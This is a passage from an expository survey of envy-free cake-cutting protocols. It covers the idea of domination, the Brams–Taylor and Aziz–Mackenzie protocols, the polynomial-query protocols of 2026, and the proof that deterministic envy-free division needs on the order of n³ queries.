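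$$v_i(X_i)\ \ge\ v_i(X_j)+v_i(R).$$

In the example both sides equal 33.3 when i is agent 1 and j is agent 2. Brams and Taylor called domination an "irrevocable advantage", and it is easy to see why. Suppose that the mediator allocates more of the residue, so that each agent k gets an extra piece $Y_k$ and a smaller residue R′ remains. Then

$$v_i(X_i\cup Y_i)-v_i(X_j\cup Y_j)\ \ge\ v_i(R)-v_i(Y_j)\ \ge\ v_i(R').$$

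The first step uses the old domination and the fact that $Y_i$ has nonnegative value. The second holds because $Y_j$ and R′ are disjoint parts of R. So agent i still dominates agent j, even if the new allocation creates envy between other agents, as Sokolov (2023) points out in *An Exponential Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for n Agents*. The domination can fail only if the mediator takes back cake he has already handed out.

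If every agent in one group dominates every agent outside it, the group can leave with what they have, and the remaining agents can divide the residue among themselves without envy. Psomas (2026), in *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption*, checks that no agent then envies another. Those who left don't envy those who stayed, because they dominate them, and they don't envy one another, because their pieces haven't changed. Those who stayed didn't envy the leavers before and have only gained since. They don't envy one another either, because valuations are additive, so combining two envy-free divisions gives another envy-free division.

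The problem for n agents thus becomes the problem for fewer agents, and the last two can use cut-and-choose. No protocol obtained the dominations with a bounded number of queries until 2016.

### A protocol that always finishes, after any number of cuts

In 1995 Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published the first envy-free protocol for any number of agents. Gasarch's *Which Unbounded Protocol for Envy Free Cake Cutting is Better?* (2015) sketches a variant. One agent cuts the cake into L pieces that she values equally, where L is the smallest number divisible by every number from 2 to n, the number of agents. With four agents, L is 12. The other agents then say whether they think the pieces are all equal. If they all do, the mediator gives each agent the same number of pieces and the protocol ends.

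If someone disagrees, there are two pieces that one agent thinks are equal and another thinks are unequal. The protocol uses this difference to divide nearly all of the cake without envy, in a way that makes these two agents dominate each other. The mediator then starts again with the small remainder. Each round adds another pair of agents who dominate each other. With four agents, after at most five rounds, one agent is dominated by all the others and can have the rest.

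So the number of rounds is bounded, but the number of cuts within a round is not. A difference of opinion gives an agent an advantage, and the mediator turns this advantage into domination by shrinking the residue until it is worth less than the advantage. Finitely many cuts are enough for any particular advantage, but the advantage can be arbitrarily small, so no function of n bounds the number of cuts.

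Robertson and Webb, and later Oleg Pikhurko, found other protocols with the same weakness. Gasarch compares them by writing ω for a finite number of cuts that can be determined only after cutting has begun. Apart from a fixed number of ordinary cuts, his variants of the Brams–Taylor and Robertson–Webb protocols both use 5ω cuts for four agents. For eight agents, the Brams–Taylor variant uses 25ω and the Robertson–Webb variant uses 13ω.

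Many people suspected that this was unavoidable. Gasarch recalls that in 1990 he and two others in the field believed no bounded envy-free protocol existed, and that the other two tried to prove it.

### Core: most of the cake, without envy

Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found a bounded protocol for four agents, and then one for any number of agents. Both rely on a subroutine called Core, which extends the first five steps of Selfridge–Conway. One agent, the cutter, divides the current residue into n pieces that she values equally. Every agent then gets a different piece, possibly trimmed, and no agent envies another. The cutter and at least one other agent get whole pieces.

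The cutter therefore values the allocated cake at 2/n of the residue or more, and the new residue R′ satisfies

$$v_{\text{cutter}}(R')\ \le\ \frac{n-2}{n}\,v_{\text{cutter}}(R).$$

With four agents, each call at least halves the residue's value to the cutter, so ten calls with the same cutter reduce it to less than a thousandth of its original value. This bound holds only for the cutter, and another agent may think the residue has hardly shrunk.

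SubCore finds suitable trims for the other n − 1 agents, adding them one at a time. Suppose the first two both like the same piece best. The first values it at 40 and her second choice at 30, and the second values it at 45 and his second choice at 25. Each marks the piece so that the part to the right of the mark is worth as much as their second choice. Say the second agent's mark is further right. He gets the piece from the *first* agent's mark onwards, which is worth at least 25 to him, and she gets her second choice whole. She values his trimmed piece at exactly 30, the same as her own.

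With more agents this can get stuck. When m agents compete for m − 1 pieces, each agent marks every contested piece so that the part to the right of the mark is worth as much to them as their best uncontested piece. If the rightmost marks on the contested pieces belong to m − 1 different agents, each of them gets one of those pieces, and the remaining agent takes a whole uncontested piece. But one agent may have the rightmost mark on two pieces. SubCore then calls itself on the current winners, ignoring their old marks and the cake to the left of the losers' marks. This frees a piece for one more agent, and the number of winners grows until every contested piece has an owner.

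Psomas reports that in 2017 Bechler and Bitikofer found a five-agent counterexample to an earlier version of SubCore. Aziz and Mackenzie changed the routine that August and added a system of tiny imaginary values to break ties. Psomas knows of no error in the corrected version, but says that he does not understand it and that few people in the field do.

Aziz and Mackenzie gave a simpler Core in a later, shorter paper, *A Bounded and Envy-Free Cake Cutting Algorithm*. It uses a search that other researchers had introduced for dividing chores. The mediator tries every order of the agents with every matching of agents to pieces. Each time, he trims each agent's piece just enough that nobody earlier in the order envies it, and he stops when the result is envy-free. This takes at most (n!)²n queries, or 72,000 for five agents.

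If the mediator calls Core n times with a different cutter each time, every agent ends up with at least 1/n of the whole cake. Before an agent's turn as cutter, the allocation is envy-free, so she has at least 1/n of what has been allocated so far. On her turn she gets exactly 1/n of the rest. A mediator willing to discard the remainder can stop there, with a division that is both proportional and envy-free. The much larger numbers below come from allocating the remainder.

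### Four agents

The residue left by one call to Core comes from at most n − 2 trimmed pieces, so the cutter values at least one of the trims at 1/(n − 2) of the residue or more. The value of that trim is her advantage over the agent who got the trimmed piece. With four agents, it is at least half of the residue. A second call with the same cutter halves the residue again, so two calls always produce a domination.

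Further calls may not make the cutter dominate another agent, because the same agent may get the most heavily trimmed piece every time. Aziz and Mackenzie solve this by exchanging pieces afterwards. In their three-agent warm-up, if an agent has received the trimmed piece in two rounds, the mediator picks the round in which she would lose less from an exchange, gives her trimmed piece to the third agent and gives her a whole piece instead. Her larger gain from the other round makes up for the loss, and the cutter now dominates both other agents.

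*A Discrete and Bounded Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol for Four Agents* (Aziz and Mackenzie, 2015) gives a protocol designed to make every agent dominate two others, which is enough to finish. In some cases, two agents both dominate the other two and can leave. In others, everyone else dominates the same agent, who gets the residue. In the remaining case, agent 1 dominates 3 and 4, agent 2 dominates 1 and 4, and agent 3 dominates 1 and 2. Agent 4 then cuts the residue into four equal pieces, and agents 1, 2 and 3 choose in that order. As in the last step of Selfridge–Conway, no one envies an agent who chose earlier, because agent 2 dominates agent 1, agent 3 dominates both, and agent 4 values the pieces equally.

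This protocol makes at most 203 cuts and, counting evaluations, close to 600 queries. Amanatidis and colleagues reduced the total to 171, with 61 cut queries and 110 evaluations. Their main saving comes from a more modest first target, in which just one agent, A, is dominated by two others, B and C. Reaching it takes at most six calls to Core. After two more calls with the fourth agent, D, as cutter, and one exchange of pieces if necessary, A and D both dominate B and C. A and D then leave, and B and C divide what remains by cut and choose.

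### Any number of agents, and the tower of six n's

With more agents there are more exchanges to arrange, and the advantages can again be arbitrarily small. Aziz and Mackenzie (2016), in *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol*, handle the second problem by turning only significant advantages into domination. An advantage is significant if it is worth at least $((n-2)/n)^B$ of the residue to the agent who has it, where B depends only on n. Calling Core B more times with that agent as cutter is guaranteed to produce that domination. The protocol uses smaller advantages for another purpose.

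The mediator first calls Core a very large number of times and records each result, which Aziz and Mackenzie call a snapshot. Suppose that in one snapshot Alice prefers her own piece to Bob's, but only by an insignificant amount. She marks off a crumb of the residue worth exactly that amount. Bob's piece plus the crumb is worth as much to her as her own piece, so she is willing to take them instead.

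Another agent may think that Alice's crumb is significant. The mediator then shrinks the rest of the residue with Core until each agent thinks that either the crumb or the rest is worth at least n times the other. If they disagree about which, those who prefer the crumb can divide it among themselves while the others divide the rest. Each gets at least 1/n of the part they prefer, a share worth at least as much to them as the whole of the other part. If they all come to agree that the crumb is significant, Alice's advantage is significant too, and the mediator starts marking off crumbs again with one more significant advantage.

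If the agents have not split up by then, a routine called GoLeft attaches crumbs to pieces one after another. Whenever each agent in a ring is willing to take the next one's piece, they all exchange at once and nobody loses. Eventually the routine reaches a piece with no crumbs left to attach, because the remaining agents all have significant advantages over it. Those agents have a significant advantage over everyone who has held that piece. Further calls to Core turn this advantage into domination, and the protocol starts again with fewer agents.

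The protocol needs many snapshots because a crumb that persuades one agent to move can make others envious. Ye and Bai (2026), in *Cutting Down the Tower*, describe a related conflict in which Alice and Bob can both need the same piece of a snapshot. The protocol handles both problems by collecting many snapshots with the same pattern of crumbs and using some of them as compensation or for other exchanges. Each attachment uses up a large share of the remaining snapshots.

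Four numbers, each much larger than the one before, keep track of all this:

| Number | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| C | snapshots with the same pattern that GoLeft starts from | $n^{n^n}$ |
| C′ | snapshots that the mediator records at the start | a tower of four n's |
| B | Core calls that turn a significant advantage into domination | a tower of five n's |
| B′ | queries in the whole protocol | a tower of six n's |

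C′ has to be large enough that some pattern occurs C times. There are at most $(n+1)^{n^2-n}$ patterns, so a tower of four is far more than enough. B has to be large enough that all the crumbs together, at most C′n² of them, barely reduce the residue. B′ has to cover all the calls to Core. Aziz and Mackenzie say they did not optimise these values. For the crumbs alone, a B on the order of n times the logarithm of C′ would be enough, but they made it exponentially larger than C′. So the tower comes more from how they chose to prove that a bound exists than from any known obstacle to a faster protocol.

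The bound was still enormous. For two agents, who don't need the protocol, the formula gives 2 to the power $2^{65536}$. Steven Brams told the mathematics magazine Plus that he did not expect the bound ever to fall far enough for such algorithms to have "any practical value".

Sokolov's manuscript of 2023 lowered the bound to

$$n^{8n^2(1+o(1))},$$

where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as n grows. Without that term, five agents would need about $5^{200}$ queries, a number of 140 digits. He kept the structure of the protocol and made the nested numbers much smaller. Aziz and Mackenzie had gone straight back to marking off crumbs after each disagreement about one, which forced them to leave an enormous gap between significant and insignificant advantages. Sokolov first calls Core again until no advantage lies near the threshold, and then a gap of a factor of n on either side is enough.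 It takes about n ln n calls to move an advantage out of the gap. His C′ is about $n^{4n^2}$, and B is only its logarithm times roughly n. He also recounted the queries in the original Core and found that the number of cuts grows like 2.62ⁿ, instead of faster than n to the power n.

The manuscript is in Russian and, as far as Psomas knows, unpublished. Psomas could not check it. Ye and Bai treated its bound as the best deterministic one when they improved on it in September 2026. By the end of November, protocols with polynomially many queries had made the bound well out of date.

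## Envy-free protocols with polynomially many queries

The protocol of Aziz and Mackenzie is slow because the mediator has to save an enormous number of partial allocations before he can rearrange any of them, and because each call to Core takes exponentially many queries by itself. Four papers from September to November 2026 address these problems, and they lowered the best deterministic bound from Sokolov's $n^{8n^2(1+o(1))}$ to $O(n^6\log n)$.

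All four still rely on domination. The mediator allocates cake without creating envy until every agent outside some group dominates every agent inside it. The outsiders then leave, and the group divides the residue.

### Saving fewer allocations

Ye and Bai reduced the number of saved allocations, called snapshots, from a tower of four n's to less than n⁴. The mediator chooses one agent as the cutter, calls Core Q² times and saves each result, where Q = n(n − 1) is the number of ordered pairs of agents. With five agents, this produces 400 snapshots.

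Alice's margin over Bob's piece is how much more she values her own, and it can be arbitrarily small. Ye and Bai call a margin large if it is at least 1/Q² of her value for the residue, and small if it is at most 1/(4n²(Q + 1)) of that threshold. If one of her margins lies in between, the mediator calls Core with Alice as the cutter until her value for the residue has shrunk by a factor of 4n²(Q + 1). The margin hasn't changed, so it is now large compared with the residue, and it stays large because the residue can only shrink. With five agents the factor is 2,100, which takes at most 15 calls. There are at most Q³ margins, and the mediator does this at most once for each.

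Now every margin is either small or large. An agent accepts a piece if her margin over it is small and rejects it if the margin is large. An agent who receives a piece she accepts in place of her own loses almost nothing, and the mediator can make up the loss with a small piece of the residue. So to give Alice a large advantage over Bob, the mediator looks for a snapshot with a piece that Alice rejects and Bob accepts. Ye and Bai call such a snapshot a witness for the pair.

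Giving Bob that piece displaces its owner. To reassign the pieces, the mediator draws an arrow from each agent to the owner of every piece she accepts. If the graph is strongly connected, meaning that every agent can be reached from every other by following arrows, then the arrow from Bob to the piece's owner is part of a cycle. Each agent in the cycle takes the next agent's piece, and the others keep their own. The result is a perfect matching, in which every agent gets a different piece that she accepts.

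If the graph isn't strongly connected, some group of agents has no arrows leading out of it. Its members reject every piece that an outsider holds, so they already have large advantages over all the outsiders. A few more calls to Core turn these advantages into domination, and the group can leave.

The mediator can redistribute each snapshot in only one way, so two pairs that need the same snapshot are in conflict. Ye and Bai avoid this by pruning the snapshots instead of saving a vast number of them. If a pair has at least one witness but fewer than Q, the mediator gives up on redistributing any of that pair's witnesses, and their pieces stay with their owners. He repeats this until every pair has either no witness or at least Q of them. Each of the Q pairs can cause this only once, at a cost of at most Q − 1 snapshots, so at least

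$$Q^2-Q(Q-1)=Q$$

snapshots remain. With five agents he loses at most 380 of the 400. He can then go through the pairs one at a time. Every pair with witnesses has at least Q of them, and the earlier pairs have used at most Q − 1, so there is always a free one.

If the pair (Alice, Bob) has no witness, Bob rejects everything that Alice rejects in the remaining snapshots. If he also rejects something that she accepts, the mediator gives Alice a larger slice of the residue than Bob. Bob doesn't envy her, because the pair (Bob, Alice) has a witness, which has given him a large advantage over her. If the two reject exactly the same pieces, they belong to the same class. The mediator calls SubCore to remove envy within each class, and arranges the shares so that SubCore trims only cake from the residue. One class then divides what is left, and all the other agents leave.

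There are always at least two classes. The cutter rejects at least one piece in every snapshot, and the owner of that piece accepts it, since her margin over her own piece is zero.

The protocol makes polynomially many calls to Core and SubCore. Ye and Bai's variant of SubCore needs on the order of 2ⁿ cut queries and n2ⁿ evaluation queries, so the total is $n^{O(1)}2^n$. The exponential factor comes only from trimming.

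### A proof short enough to check

In October Psomas published a protocol with a worse bound, $2^{O(n\log n)}$. For three agents his explicit formula gives about five billion queries, while Selfridge and Conway's protocol needs 14. After the trouble with SubCore he thought the field needed a protocol that people could understand, ideally one he could teach in a single lecture, so he turned down some faster protocols as too complicated. Two language models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT-6 Astra, generated the first versions of all the proofs. Psomas rewrote most of them and checked every line.

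The protocol repeats a round that trims, reassigns and repairs.

To trim n pieces, the mediator uses the search from the simplified Core of Aziz and Mackenzie, trying every order of the agents with every order of the pieces and always trimming from the front. Psomas proves directly that some pair of orders works. In the proof, each piece is divided into crumbs worth at most δ to every agent, and each agent starts with an empty part at the end of one piece. If nobody envies an agent, her part grows by one crumb. If there is a cycle of envy, each agent in it takes the part of the next agent, whom she envies. When neither step is possible, no agent envies another by more than δ, and the agents can be ordered so that each envies only later ones. The mediator's trim for that order leaves end parts contained in the agents' parts.

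Suppose that every order fails. Then each failed trim has a positive amount of envy that remains no matter how we lengthen the end parts. There are finitely many orders, so one of these amounts is the smallest. Choosing δ below it gives a contradiction.

A successful trim leaves at least one piece whole. In addition, for any group of agents who all hold trimmed pieces, some agent outside the group must value one of the group's pieces exactly as much as her own piece. Without these conditions, a mediator could prevent envy by trimming every piece down to nothing.

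Reassignment is necessary because Core may give the cutter an advantage over an agent whom she already dominates. The mediator then looks for another agent with a sizeable advantage over someone she doesn't dominate. If there is none, every agent is nearly indifferent between her own new piece and those of all the agents she doesn't dominate, so she loses almost nothing by exchanging hers for one of them. Suppose the cutter's advantage is over Carol. Psomas sorts the agents' losses from taking Carol's new piece into n − 1 ranges, each with an upper limit 4n² times that of the next. Only n − 2 agents can fall into these ranges, because the cutter's loss lies above them all and Carol's is zero. So one range is empty, and it separates the agents with larger losses from those with smaller ones. Some agent in the first group, say Alice, doesn't dominate some agent in the second, say Bob. The mediator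 gives Carol's new piece to Bob and passes other pieces around a loop to make room. Everyone's loss is small, and Alice now has an advantage over Bob that is larger than these losses by a factor of about 4n².

These exchanges create envy, but each agent's envy is at most ε times her value for the residue. To remove it, the mediator cuts the residue into small cells, and the agents take turns picking their favourite until each has n − 1 cells. The mediator then puts each agent's cells in front of her old bundle and trims the resulting n pieces. The trim removes all envy, so the repair can fail only if the trim cuts through the cells into an old bundle.

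To see that this can't happen, let a piece's level be the number of whole cells it has left, or −1 if its old bundle has been cut. Some piece is whole and has level n − 1. If another had level −1, some level in between would be empty, because there are n + 1 levels and only n pieces. Each piece above the empty level would then be at least two levels higher than every piece below it, and its original owner would strictly prefer it to those pieces. This is because she likes each of her cells at least as much as the cell any other agent picked one round later, and her extra cell is worth more than ε. So the original owners of the upper pieces would hold all of them. The other agents would all hold trimmed pieces, and nobody outside their group would like one of these as much as her own piece, which contradicts the tie property.

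After the repair, repeated calls to Core with Alice as the cutter shrink the residue until she dominates whoever holds Bob's old bundle. Each round adds at least one dominated pair, so a group can leave after at most n² rounds. The number of queries is exponential because of the $(n!)^2$ pairs of orders in a trim and because the repair takes about n/ε queries, where ε can be as small as $(4n^2)^{-(n+1)}$.

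### Paying off envy with cake

Also in October, *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gave a randomized protocol that uses no trimming. It finishes with probability one, the division is always exactly envy-free, and the expected number of queries is $\tilde O(n^{30})$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The expectation is over the mediator's random choices, so the bound holds for every set of valuations.

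Mackenzie and Suzuki take the snapshots, the small and large margins and the exchange loops from Ye and Bai, and replace Core and SubCore with a repair that pays envious agents. The idea comes from Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah, who showed that if bundles are assigned to maximise total value, suitable payments can remove all envy. In Mackenzie and Suzuki's example, Alice values her own bundle at 0.60 and Bob's at 0.50, while Bob values his own at 0.32 and hers at 0.40. If Alice is paid 0.02 and Bob 0.11, Alice compares 0.62 with 0.61 and Bob compares 0.43 with 0.42, so both prefer their own bundle by 0.01. Maximising the total matters because paying one agent can make another envious, who must then be paid too. When the total is as high as possible, these payments can't keep growing around a cycle of agents.

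Unlike money, a piece of cake used as payment may be worth 0.11 to Bob and 0.15 to Alice. In the example, an agent who misjudges the comparison by at most 0.004 still prefers her own bundle by at least 0.006. But agents can have almost identical valuations, and then the margin for error almost vanishes. Mackenzie and Suzuki make both the margin and the error proportional to how much the agents disagree about the cake reserved for payments, so the error is zero if two agents agree about it completely.

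The mediator selects the reserve at random, so it is likely to be worth roughly the same fraction of the available cake to everyone. He adds small random pieces to the bundles before assigning them, which makes near ties between competing assignments unlikely. He compensates agents mostly with whole cells and makes up the remainder with a piece that starts at a random point of the reserve. The compensation is worth exactly the required amount to its recipient. Other agents may value a few parts of the cake very differently from her, but a random piece rarely contains much of those parts. After each attempt, he checks every inequality and starts again if one fails. Each repair attempt succeeds with probability above 0.98.

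The mediator also needs an initial advantage. If the agents disagree substantially, he gets it from two small pieces that they rank differently. If they disagree only slightly, he first allocates almost all of the cake, leaving a residue small enough for a slight advantage to matter. If he finds no disagreement, he tries an equal division.

Most random choices succeed, but a deterministic mediator still has to find one that does, and testing a new cut takes new queries. Mackenzie and Suzuki therefore left open whether a deterministic protocol could use polynomially many queries. Their bound is also far from practical. With four agents, a single repair attempt uses 2⁵²⁸ (around 10¹⁵⁹) random sample points. According to Aziz, they lowered the expected number of queries to $\tilde O(n^5)$ in a note of 12 November.

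### A deterministic round

In November Aziz answered the deterministic question. His protocol repeats four steps:

1. Core. A fixed cutter divides the residue into n pieces that she values equally, and the mediator trims them.
2. Test. If everyone outside some group now dominates everyone inside it, the group divides the residue among themselves.
3. Reassignment. Otherwise the mediator finds an advantage over an agent whom its owner doesn't yet dominate, exchanging new pieces if necessary.
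4. Repair. He removes the envy that the exchange has caused and allocates nearly all of the residue, which turns the advantage into domination.

Aziz illustrates the round with three agents, who value the thirds of the cake as follows. Only comparisons within a column matter, so the columns need not have the same total.

| Piece | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1 | 1 | 1 |
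| Second third | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Last third | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Agent 1, the cutter, divides the cake into thirds. Agents 2 and 3 both want the last third, so the mediator trims it to its right half, which agent 2 values at 2, the same as the second third. Agent 1 gets the first third, agent 2 the second, and agent 3 the trimmed piece. The left half of the last third is the residue, which agents 1, 2 and 3 value at 0.5, 2 and 2.5.

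Agent 1 dominates agent 3, because her advantage of 0.5 equals her value for the residue. There are no other dominations, so no group can divide the residue on its own yet. Agent 2 has an advantage of 1 over agent 1, whom she doesn't dominate, so the mediator can use this advantage without exchanging anything. The repair gives each agent nearly a third of the residue and leaves at most 1/72 of it. Agent 2 values what is left at less than 0.03, so she now dominates agent 1, as does agent 3. After the next call to Core, agent 1 can take everything that remains.

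An exchange is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose that in a later round agent 1 already dominates agent 3, and that agents 2 and 3 both value the new thirds at 1, 1 and 4. The mediator trims the last third to a quarter of its length and gives it to agent 3, so agent 1's only new advantage is over agent 3. Agents 2 and 3 are now indifferent between all three pieces. If they swap, agent 1 gains an advantage over agent 2 worth the whole residue to her. She still dominates agent 3, because the swap leaves the earlier bundles unchanged.

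Aziz's repair differs from Psomas's in two ways. First, the mediator extends every bundle at both ends, with n − 1 small buffers at the front and a large part of the residue at the back, so one trim uses up nearly all of the residue and the protocol doesn't have to keep calling Core. Second, every agent values the buffers almost equally, so the agents don't have to take turns picking. The same argument about levels shows that the trim never goes past the buffers.

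In an example with three bundles and a residue worth 72 to everyone, agent 3 values her own bundle at 4 and agent 2's at 5. Without buffers, the mediator would cut a fifth off agent 2's bundle. With two buffers worth 2 each in front of every bundle, he removes half of one buffer instead.

The buffers have to be extremely even, because the envy that a reassignment creates can be as small as $(4n^2)^{-(n+1)}$ of the residue, or about one part in 1.7 million for three agents. Aziz starts with a plan that gives every bundle fixed fractions of each stretch of residue, which is fair to everyone but can't be carried out exactly. He then adjusts the plan until bundles share only a few stretches. The mediator cuts each of these in two and repeats the adjustment. The cut is made at the median of the agents' halfway points, weighted by how much each agent values the stretch. Neither side then has more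 than three quarters of the agents' combined value for the stretch, so the unevenness shrinks geometrically. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the precision, and a repair needs polynomially many queries apart from its trim.

### Trimming without trying every assignment

That leaves trimming as the only exponential step. Suppose that every agent values every stretch of cake at more than zero. (Aziz handles worthless stretches by simulating agents with such valuations.) Then only one set of end parts is envy-free and has the tie property, and these parts are the longest that any envy-free trim of the same pieces can leave. The mediator doesn't know which agent should get which part.

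If he knew which agent would be assigned to which piece, he could keep an estimate of what each agent's final part is worth to her, starting at infinity. In each round he would cut every piece down to the longest end part that no agent values above her estimate, and then lower the assigned agent's estimate to her value for that part. After n rounds all the estimates would be exact. Aziz compares this to the Bellman–Ford algorithm for shortest paths, in which estimated distances settle after a similar number of rounds. But there are n! possible assignments, and following each one separately would take exponentially many queries.

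Following a wrong assignment is still informative. Its estimates also fall to the true values within n rounds, but unlike the estimates of a correct assignment, they may then fall below those values.

Aziz lets all n! assignments share the same queries. The mediator sorts the many different estimates that the assignments give for Alice, picks 8(2n + 1) evenly spaced entries, and asks Alice to mark only these values on each of the n pieces. He rounds every other estimate up to the next selected entry. He then does the same with the lengths to which the assignments would cut each piece. A round takes O(n³) queries, regardless of how many assignments he is following.

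Rounding up can make an estimate too high but never too low, so the estimates in correct assignments still stay at or above the true value. Those in some wrong assignments may also remain above it. Aziz proves that after 4n rounds at least five eighths of the assignments have no estimate above the true value, so each agent's median estimate is at most her true value.

The mediator now checks whether all the medians are correct. He cuts each piece to the longest end part that no agent values above her median, notes which agents value that part at exactly their median, and runs a standard matching algorithm on these ties. If all the medians are correct, the matching shows who gets which part, and the trim is finished. If not, he finds an agent whose median is too low. The correct assignments have higher estimates for her, so he can discard every assignment whose estimate for her is at or below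 that median, which is at least half of them.

Take only agents 2 and 3 from the example, with the first and last thirds of the cake. There are two assignments, so the mediator has nothing to round. The correct one gives the first third to agent 2. Their estimates develop as follows:

| Round | Correct assignment: agent 2, agent 3 | Reverse assignment: agent 2, agent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 5 | 4, 1 |
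| 2 | 1, 1.25 | 0.8, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1.25 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| 4 | 1, 1.25 | 0.64, 0.8 |
| 8 | 1, 1.25 | 0.41, 0.51 |

With two numbers, Aziz takes the lower one as the median, so the medians are 0.41 and 0.51. Cutting the pieces to these medians leaves neither whole, which is impossible in a correct trim. The mediator finds that agent 2's median is too low and discards the reverse assignment. The medians in the next phase, 1 and 1.25, pass the check. Agent 2 gets the whole first third, and agent 3 gets the last quarter of the other piece.

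Each failed check at least halves the number of assignments, so the mediator needs at most 1 + log₂(n!) phases, which is O(n log n). The cost of a trim is therefore

$$O(n\log n)\ \text{phases}\ \times\ 4n\ \text{rounds}\ \times\ O(n^3)\ \text{queries}\ =\ O(n^5\log n).$$

For ten agents, this means 22 phases of 40 rounds, with up to 33,600 queries in each round, or about 30 million in total. Psomas's search may need nearly 6 × 10¹⁴ cuts. Ye and Bai's exponential routine probably still needs fewer queries than either at this size, since n2ⁿ is only about 10,000.

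Each round of the protocol uses at most two trims, and at most n² rounds need a repair. The main text of Aziz's paper therefore proves a bound of $O(n^7\log n)$, which the proof checker Lean has verified. An appendix improves the bound to $O(n^6\log n)$, using an argument from a note by Procaccia. The mediator makes n − 1 calls to Core with the same cutter and exchanges pieces across all of them at once. One repair then produces a dominated group instead of a single dominated pair. If the group contains more than half of the agents, a second repair lets its members leave instead, and the others divide the residue. The number of agents at least halves each time, so O(n) trims are enough for the entire division. A later protocol uses only O(n³) queries.

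### Computation between the queries

Aziz's protocol makes polynomially many queries but is slow to run, because the mediator starts each trim with a list of all n! assignments and updates every one in every round. With 20 agents, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments. Aziz bounds the computation by $n!\,n^{O(1)}$ arithmetic operations. Mackenzie and Suzuki's randomised protocol needs more queries but only polynomially many operations on average, if each exact arithmetic operation on real numbers counts as one. Of the four protocols, theirs is the only one with polynomial bounds on both queries and operations.

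### Chores

The same problem exists for chores, where the cake is something nobody wants, such as a stretch of road to clean, and no agent may think that someone else has an easier share. Domination is then reversed, so the agents who stay to divide the remaining chores must dominate those who leave, because only their shares will get worse.

Aziz shows that trimming chores reduces to trimming cake if agents and pieces swap roles, and obtains an envy-free protocol for chores with $O(n^7\log n)$ queries. The sharper argument in his appendix covers only cake. He also reports that Alireza Farhadi and MohammadTaghi Hajiaghayi announced two protocols in November. The first is deterministic and divides chores with $2^{n\log_2 n+O(n)}$ queries. The second is randomised and divides either cake or chores with $O(n^{12}\log n)$ queries on average.

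## The exact query count for envy-free division: n³

Aziz's bound of O(n⁶ log n) was far above the best lower bound, which was then 17 years old. In 2009, Procaccia proved in *Thou Shalt Covet Thy Neighbor's Cake* that every deterministic envy-free protocol needs at least on the order of n² queries.

### Why n² queries are unavoidable

The adversary in the proof has every agent answer the mediator's queries as if they valued the cake uniformly, so an interval of length 0.3 is worth 0.3 to everyone. These answers don't determine how the value is spread between the points the mediator has asked about. If Alice has said that the interval from 0.2 to 0.5 is worth 0.3 to her, and the mediator has asked her about no point inside it, all of that value may lie in a sliver at 0.41. Such an interval is called unexplored.

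Suppose the mediator now announces a division. Alice's piece is certain to be worth only as much as the unexplored intervals that lie entirely inside it, because if she shares an unexplored interval with someone else, all its value may lie in the other agent's part. If one unexplored interval is worth more to Alice than this certain value, the adversary can put all of that interval's value into a part that belongs to Bob, and Alice will envy him. So the mediator can't safely stop until every agent's certain value is at least as large as the value of each of her unexplored intervals.

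The cake has length 1, so at least half of the agents get pieces with a total width of at most 2/n. Because the answers were uniform, such an agent's certain value is at most 2/n, and none of her unexplored intervals may be longer than that. She therefore needs at least n/2 unexplored intervals, and since each query adds at most two, she must have answered at least about n/4 queries. With 100 agents, for example, an agent who has answered 24 queries has at most 49 unexplored intervals, and one of them must be longer than 0.02. At least 50 agents must therefore answer at least 25 queries each, or 1,250 in total. For n agents, the total is at least about n²/8.

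Proportional division is much easier against the same adversary. The mediator can cut the cake into 100 equal slices and ask each agent what her own slice is worth. Each says 1/100, so 100 queries are enough. For envy-freeness, he also has to know how each agent values the cake that the others get, because any large unexplored interval could contain a sliver that she would envy. The number of queries therefore grows with the number of pairs of agents. A proportional division never takes more than about n log n queries, so this argument was the first proof that envy-freeness is harder than proportionality.

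Procaccia thought the true bound was probably higher. His proof treats the agents separately, since Alice's answers don't help find a suitable piece for Bob, and he suspected that this limited it to n². He suggested considering several agents' pieces at once. Aziz and Mackenzie announced a cubic lower bound in 2017, but the public version of Mackenzie's thesis omits the proof, as Farhadi and Hajiaghayi (2026) point out in *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division*.

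### Settling each comparison once

*Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Ye, 2026) proves that deterministic protocols need Θ(n³) queries to find an envy-free division. Eleven contributors, including Aziz, Mackenzie, Procaccia, Psomas, Shah and Suzuki, posted it on the preprint site Hexagon. The second version is dated 2 December. They produced the proof with OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra and, according to Gasarch, plan to release a human-written version within a few months.

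With n agents and n bundles, there are n² comparisons to make, such as whether Alice would rather have Bob's bundle than her own. The protocol settles each comparison permanently, using O(n) queries on average, for a total of O(n³). Aziz's earlier bound amounts to about n⁴ log n queries per comparison.

In Mackenzie and Suzuki's protocol, the mediator asks every agent to evaluate the cake up to each new cut, so that he can later compute the value of any bundle without further queries. This takes n evaluations per cut. To stay within O(n) queries per comparison, a protocol that works this way can make only a constant number of new cuts for each comparison.

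The mediator uses prices to settle a comparison. In Mackenzie and Suzuki's example, Alice values her own bundle at 0.60 and Bob's at 0.50, while Bob values his own at 0.32 and hers at 0.40. Their total value is 0.92, and it would be 0.90 if they swapped. Whenever an assignment has the highest possible total, there are prices, called supporting prices, at which every agent, if she had to buy a bundle, would be content to buy the one she has. Here Alice's bundle must cost between 0.08 and 0.10 more than Bob's. If the difference were smaller, Bob would rather buy hers, and if it were larger, Alice would rather buy his. The mediator can compute the prices without any queries because he already knows the values.

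A price difference of 0.09 leaves both agents with 0.01 of slack. Instead of charging Alice, the mediator gives Bob a piece of the residue that both agents value at about 0.09. The mediator then allocates more cake without creating envy until both agents value the residue at less than their slack. From then on, Alice and Bob dominate each other, and the mediator never has to compare their bundles again.

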